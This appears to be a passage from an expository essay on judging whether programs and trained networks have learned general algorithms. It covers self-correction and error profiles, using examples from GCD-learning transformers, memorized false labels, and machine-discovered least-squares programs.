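An evaluator who suspects errors on one kind of input can do better by testing that kind separately. A thousand tests without an error on pairs with long carries bound the error rate for those pairs at about 0.3%. A million tests on random pairs might include only a few pairs with long carries.

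### Wrong answers and missing answers

A procedure that lacks the right answer can return a wrong one or signal that it has none. The share of inputs answered correctly doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers in average-case complexity, which studies how hard problems are on typical inputs, define the two cases separately. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *Average-Case Complexity*, describe two kinds of heuristic. Let A be the procedure, f the target function, and x an input from the test distribution.

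- An *errorless heuristic* always returns either f(x) or a failure symbol, ⊥, and the chance of ⊥ is at most δ.
- An ordinary *heuristic* may return wrong answers, and the chance that A(x) differs from f(x) is at most δ.

The table of 3,830 sums modulo 113 can be of either kind, depending on whether it returns 0 or ⊥ for missing pairs. The version with zeros gets slightly more sums right, 30.6% against 30.0%, because a few of the zeros are correct. Most users would still prefer the version with ⊥, because they would know which sums to work out some other way. The version with zeros returns 8,860 wrong answers that look just like the right ones.

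Replacing ⊥ with an arbitrary answer turns an errorless heuristic into an ordinary one. The reverse conversion requires a way to check answers, which exists for only some problems.

An error count can also give a different impression from an error rate. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) defines a heuristic's error frequency as the number of inputs of length n that it gets wrong. If a heuristic fails on 2^(n/2) of the 2^n strings of n bits, its error rate approaches zero as n grows, while its error count keeps increasing.

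### Repairing a program with its own answers

For some functions, a program's right answers are enough to correct its wrong ones. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) called this self-correction in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. It may be a reason to set the threshold at a particular score, because above a certain score every right answer can be recovered from the program.

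The simplest example is f(x) = cx mod p, where p is a prime and c a fixed multiplier. This function is linear, so for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r),

with all arithmetic modulo p. Take p = 113 and c = 5, so that f(20) = 100. With r = 60, the two values on the right are f(80) = 61 and f(60) = 74, and 61 − 74 = −13, which is 100 modulo 113.

Suppose a program P is meant to compute f but is wrong on a fraction e of the inputs. To find f(x), the corrector picks r at random, runs P on x + r and on r, and subtracts. Since r is random, x + r is equally likely to be any input, whatever x is. Each of the two runs is therefore wrong with probability e, so P(x + r) − P(r) is right with probability at least 1 − 2e. This holds for every x, including those on which P always fails.

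If e = 0.1, one such vote has at least an 80% chance of being right. The corrector can repeat the vote with new random values of r and take the majority. Three votes give the right answer at least 89.6% of the time, 11 votes at least 98.8%, and 21 votes at least 99.9%. With 101 votes, the chance of a wrong majority is below 1 in 70 million.

The evaluator may not need to know the right answers to find out whether P is good enough. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains such a test for the function x mod R. One part checks whether P(x₁ + x₂) equals P(x₁) + P(x₂) for random inputs. A program that always returns 0 would pass this, so a second part checks whether P(z + 1) equals P(z) + 1.

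A similar test for modular multiplication passes programs that are wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and fails those that are wrong on at least 1 in 16. Programs with error rates in between may pass or fail. The test takes about 7,100 rounds to reach 99% confidence. If a program is wrong on at most 1 in 16 inputs, 56 rounds of correction give the right answer to any chosen multiplication with 99% confidence.

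### A table with 30% of the entries

The majority argument holds only if 1 − 2e is more than one half, so P must be right on more than 75% of inputs. For a table that holds only 30% of the entries, e is 0.7 and the guarantee 1 − 2e is negative. The result of correction then depends on what the table returns for the other 70%.

The results below are for cx mod p with a large p and many votes. The 30% of stored entries are a random selection.

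| Program | Right before correction | Right after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on any 10% of inputs | 90% | 100% |
| Returns cx + 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 30% stored, ⊥ for the rest | 30% | 100% |
| 30% stored, 0 for the rest | 30% | Only x = 0 |
| Returns dx, with another multiplier d | Only x = 0 | Only x = 0 |

The chance that the table holds both x + r and r is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If missing entries return ⊥, the corrector can discard incomplete tries until it finds a complete one, which takes about 11 tries on average and always gives the right answer. If missing entries return 0, both entries are missing in 49% of tries, and each of those tries counts as a vote for 0, so the corrector gets almost no answers right from the same stored entries.

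Correction also gives full marks to the program that returns cx + 1, because the extra 1 cancels in the subtraction. This fits the earlier impression that a procedure that adds correctly and then adds 1 is close to a general algorithm, even though its coverage score is zero.

However, the table with ⊥ does just as well, though it only stores answers. The corrector supplies the missing generality by using the linearity of f, much as the filter that Janati and colleagues examined supplied the grouping of pairs by their sums. So a program that a corrector can repair need not contain a general algorithm itself.

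Warmbrand describes a requirement that partly addresses this problem. The tester and corrector must be "different", meaning that, not counting their calls to P, they run faster than any correct program for f, so they cannot simply compute f themselves. Addition modulo 113 would violate this requirement because the corrector would have to add modulo 113 to choose its inputs.

The last row of the table shows another limit. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states that, for strings of bits, correction recovers the linear function that the program is close to. If the evaluator intended a different function, correction only makes the program more consistently wrong.

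### Which functions have a threshold

Self-correction works for any function that is *random self-reducible*, meaning that its value at any input is easy to compute from its values at random inputs. Linear functions have this property, as do polynomials over a large enough finite field. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 random inputs instead of two. Each vote is then right with probability at least 1 − (d + 1)e, so a majority vote requires e to be below 1/(2(d + 1)). For a linear function, this gives the same 75% threshold as before. For a polynomial of degree 9, the program has to be right on more than 95% of inputs.

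The best-studied case is the multiplication of two matrices, or grids of numbers. If R and S are random matrices, then

AB = (A + R)(B + S) − (A + R)S − R(B + S) + RS.

A program that is right on a share α of random pairs gets all four products right with probability at least 4α − 3, which is positive only when α is above 75%. The corrector can quickly test whether a product is correct, so it can keep trying until it succeeds. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as proportional to 1/(4α − 3). That factor is about 1.7 when α is 90% and 25 when α is 76%, and it grows without limit as α falls toward 75%.

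But the 75% threshold comes from the method, not the problem. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues, 2022) proves that a program for matrix multiplication over a prime field that is right on only a tiny share α of inputs can be turned into one that is right on all of them with high probability. When the field is large enough, the computation required grows in proportion to 1/α⁴, a factor of 100 million at α = 1%.

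The kind of error also matters. In *Matrix Multiplication Reductions*, Gola (2024) grades programs by the share of entries they get right in the product matrix. For matrices of 0s and 1s, with arithmetic modulo 2, a program can be corrected with only 51% of the entries right if its errors all go in one direction. When errors go in both directions, Gola uses the standard method, which needs a high share of correct entries, such as 90%.

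For other problems, correct answers on anything less than all inputs are not enough. A program that stores only half of a list of numbers can answer half of the questions about individual entries, but the other half of the list can't be recovered from those answers. Asadi and colleagues prove more generally that, for some linear problems, a program can't be corrected when its success rate is averaged over both the stored data and the questions.

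*On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* (Feigenbaum and Fortnow, 1993) gives strong evidence that NP-complete problems, a large family of hard puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, do not allow this kind of reduction when all the random inputs are chosen in advance. If any of them did, a standard conjecture of complexity theory would be false.

The list of functions that qualify is still growing. For 40 years, experts had to work out each reduction by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) automated the search and found reductions for 64 of 80 functions, including the first known one for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that many neural networks use. The lack of a known corrector for a function is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

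Self-correction gives a principled threshold for some functions, provided the evaluator also fixes the correction method and how much computation it may use. It doesn't give a general threshold for calling something an algorithm, because the required score ranges from nearly zero to nearly 100%, and a task such as recognizing photographs has no obvious formula for recovering one picture's label from the labels of random other pictures.

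### Greatest common divisors

A network's errors can be so regular that a few rules describe its whole coverage set. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers on the problem that Euclid's method solves. The inputs were random pairs of numbers up to a million, written in some base. There are 10^12 such pairs, so almost none of the test pairs had appeared in training.

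The base-10 model followed three rules. It gave the same answer to almost all pairs with the same greatest common divisor. It was right when that divisor was a product of one number from {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} and one from {1, 5, 25}. Otherwise it returned the largest such product that divides the true answer. For example, it answered 5 for pairs with a greatest common divisor of 15, 10 for those with 30, and 1 for those with 7.

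The model seems to have learned to check a number's last digits, which would explain these rules. In base 10, the last digits show whether a number is divisible by 2, 4, 5 or 25, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 7.

Charton tested the model on two distributions. On random pairs, it got 84.7% right. On a set in which each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 appeared equally often, it handled only 13 of the 100 divisors correctly. The first score is much higher because most random pairs have small greatest common divisors. About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor except 1, so always answering 1 would score about 61%. The base-997 model scored 61.3% and handled only one divisor correctly.

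The rules are more useful than either score because they imply a score for any mixture of divisors. For random pairs, they imply about 84%, which is close to the measured figure.

The rules also show why voting would not repair this model. Adding a multiple of a to b doesn't change their greatest common divisor, so a corrector could generate many new pairs with the same right answer. But the model gives nearly all of them the same wrong answer.

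Coverage grew in steps during training. One base-1000 model stayed at 13 correct divisors for about 100 training rounds. Then it learned to recognize 3, and soon after, the products of 3 with divisors it already knew, for a total of 22. An evaluator who tracked only the share of correct answers would have seen a modest rise, but the list of divisors shows that the model had gained one new ability that applied to many of them.

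Later work has found similar regularities in harder tasks. The networks in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) had to raise one number to the power of another and give the remainder after division by a third. Between two points late in training, accuracy rose from 20% to 100% for every divisor in the range that is a multiple of 23 (23, 46, 69 and 92).

In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) studied networks that predict distant terms of the Collatz sequence, in which an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd n by 3n + 1. When generalized, the rule that described the networks' right answers also accounted for about 90% of their wrong ones.

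A pattern of errors can depend on the test distribution too. In the exponentiation experiments, one partly trained network returned 19 for all 10,012 test problems whose right answer was 91, but only 512 of those problems were distinct. In a larger sample without duplicates, the most common wrong answer was 1. The network apparently returned 19 for common inputs and defaulted to 1 for rare ones.

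Some networks can't be described so simply. When Charton trained models on data in which all the divisors were equally common, the three rules only partly held.

### False answers on top of a general method

Wrong answers can also be exceptions that a network has memorized. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums of two numbers between 1000 and 4999. In 5% of the examples, they replaced the correct sum with one that was wrong in every digit. The trained network reproduced nearly all the false sums and was almost always right on new pairs.

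If the network was wrong only on those false examples, its errors covered about 2,000 of 16 million possible pairs, or 0.0125%. It would still fail a worst-case grade or a test on the 2,000 examples alone. But its grade on untrained inputs would be nearly perfect, since all the known errors are on training inputs. The usual worry is the opposite, that a network does well on the training examples and badly elsewhere.

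The order of learning was the opposite of grokking. Early in training, the network gave the correct sums even for the examples with false labels, although it had never seen those correct sums. It learned the false labels only later.

Du and colleagues then looked for signs that the finished network still calculated the correct sum before returning the false one. They read out an intermediate layer as if it were the last. For the false examples, this layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the false one about 10%. In the next layer, the false digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

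This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a network that added the two leading digits and ignored any carry would also get the first digit right about half the time. Two other findings are more convincing. When Du and colleagues gave the network the correct first digit for a false example, it completed the correct sum almost perfectly. When they replaced the activity of certain neurons with their activity from before memorization, the false answers became much less likely, while performance on other sums hardly changed.

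The network seems to have a general method with a few exceptions built in. A low score on the false examples does not count against that method. A person who has memorized one wrong product can still know how to multiply. Du and colleagues note that their networks are small and generalization would collapse if enough labels were false.

### A program that is plainly an algorithm

Doubts about whether a network has learned an algorithm do not arise for a program that anyone can read. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) had language models write and revise programs for least squares, a standard problem in statistics. Given m measurements and a formula with n unknown numbers, where m is larger than n, the program must choose values for the unknowns that minimize the sum of the squared mismatches between the formula and the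 measurements. A solution passes if its mismatch is at most 1 + ε times the smallest achievable one.

The search favored fast programs that met a chosen accuracy target. It found one program using two kinds of problems and a target of ε = 0.0001. One kind had 20,000 measurements and 1,000 unknowns, and the other had 30,000 and 2,000. Their condition numbers, which measure how strongly small errors in the data can affect the solution, also differed greatly. On problems with other sizes and condition numbers, the program was still accurate enough and ran faster than all the standard methods in the comparison. It also worked for looser accuracy targets, but it missed a target of 0.000001.

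The program should be graded separately on each dimension. It extends well in size and conditioning but poorly in precision, so it is useful for getting a rough answer to a large problem but not for getting an answer accurate to six decimal places.

Another program from the same work has a sharper limit. It prepares for the full calculation using a sample of about 3,800 of the 30,000 rows of data, chosen partly at random. This works when the information is spread evenly over the rows, but if a few rows contain information found nowhere else, the sample can miss them.

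Pirazzini and Lange tested this program on nine tasks, with 15 runs each. It passed every run on the five tasks with evenly spread information and none on the four with concentrated information. In the failed tasks, the largest errors ranged from 0.83 to 23, against a target of 0.0001. Even the perfect results are limited evidence. If the 15 runs on a task were independent, passing all of them would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, and the runs used only five different matrices with three random starts each.

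When two of the ten training examples were matrices with concentrated information, the resulting program passed 11 to 13 of the 15 runs on each hard task. Its largest error was 0.00027, so even the runs it failed were close to the target.

The first sampling program is about a hundred lines long and contains no stored answers. It is an algorithm by any ordinary standard, so its failure on four tasks shows only that it has limits. Established methods also have limits. On a set of particle-physics data, a textbook method based on Cholesky factorization could not reach an accuracy of 10^−12. The more robust QR method could, but it took 243 seconds, compared with 48 for a program from the search. A worst-case grade favors the QR method, but a user whose problems resemble the training examples might reasonably prefer the faster program.

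### A threshold or a profile

Bogdanov and Trevisan faced a similar choice when they defined what it means for an algorithm to be fast on typical inputs. A limit on the median running time would allow an algorithm that is fast on two thirds of inputs and far too slow on the rest. They considered the 99th percentile but observed that "each such threshold would be arbitrary". Their definition instead requires the share of inputs taking longer than t steps to shrink at a certain rate as t grows, which avoids choosing a single threshold.

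The same approach suits coverage. A profile would state which kinds of input a procedure handles, how far it extends in size and precision, and whether it returns wrong answers or ⊥ when it fails. People deciding whether to use the procedure still need a yes or no. They can get one from the profile by applying their own threshold to the inputs they expect, but they could not reconstruct the profile from someone else's score.

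A profile can be too long to be useful. The partial table's profile would have to list its stored pairs, whereas three rules describe the coverage of Charton's base-10 model. The length of a profile may be a better guide to generality than a score. This is similar to Seiller's requirement of a succinct description, but applied to the coverage set. Profile length has trouble with the same case, the complete table, because that table has the shortest possible profile, "every input".

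"General algorithm" therefore seems better as a name for a profile than for a score above some threshold, at least when the profile is short. To test this, researchers could give one group of forecasters the held-out test scores of a range of trained networks, give another group a profile of limited length for each network, and ask both to predict the networks' scores on new test distributions. If the groups did equally well, little would be lost by using a threshold instead of a profile. For Charton's base-10 model, the group with the profile would easily predict better. Large language models would be a harder test, because nobody yet knows whether their coverage on most tasks has a short description. If it does not, a score with a clearly stated distribution may be the most an evaluator can report.
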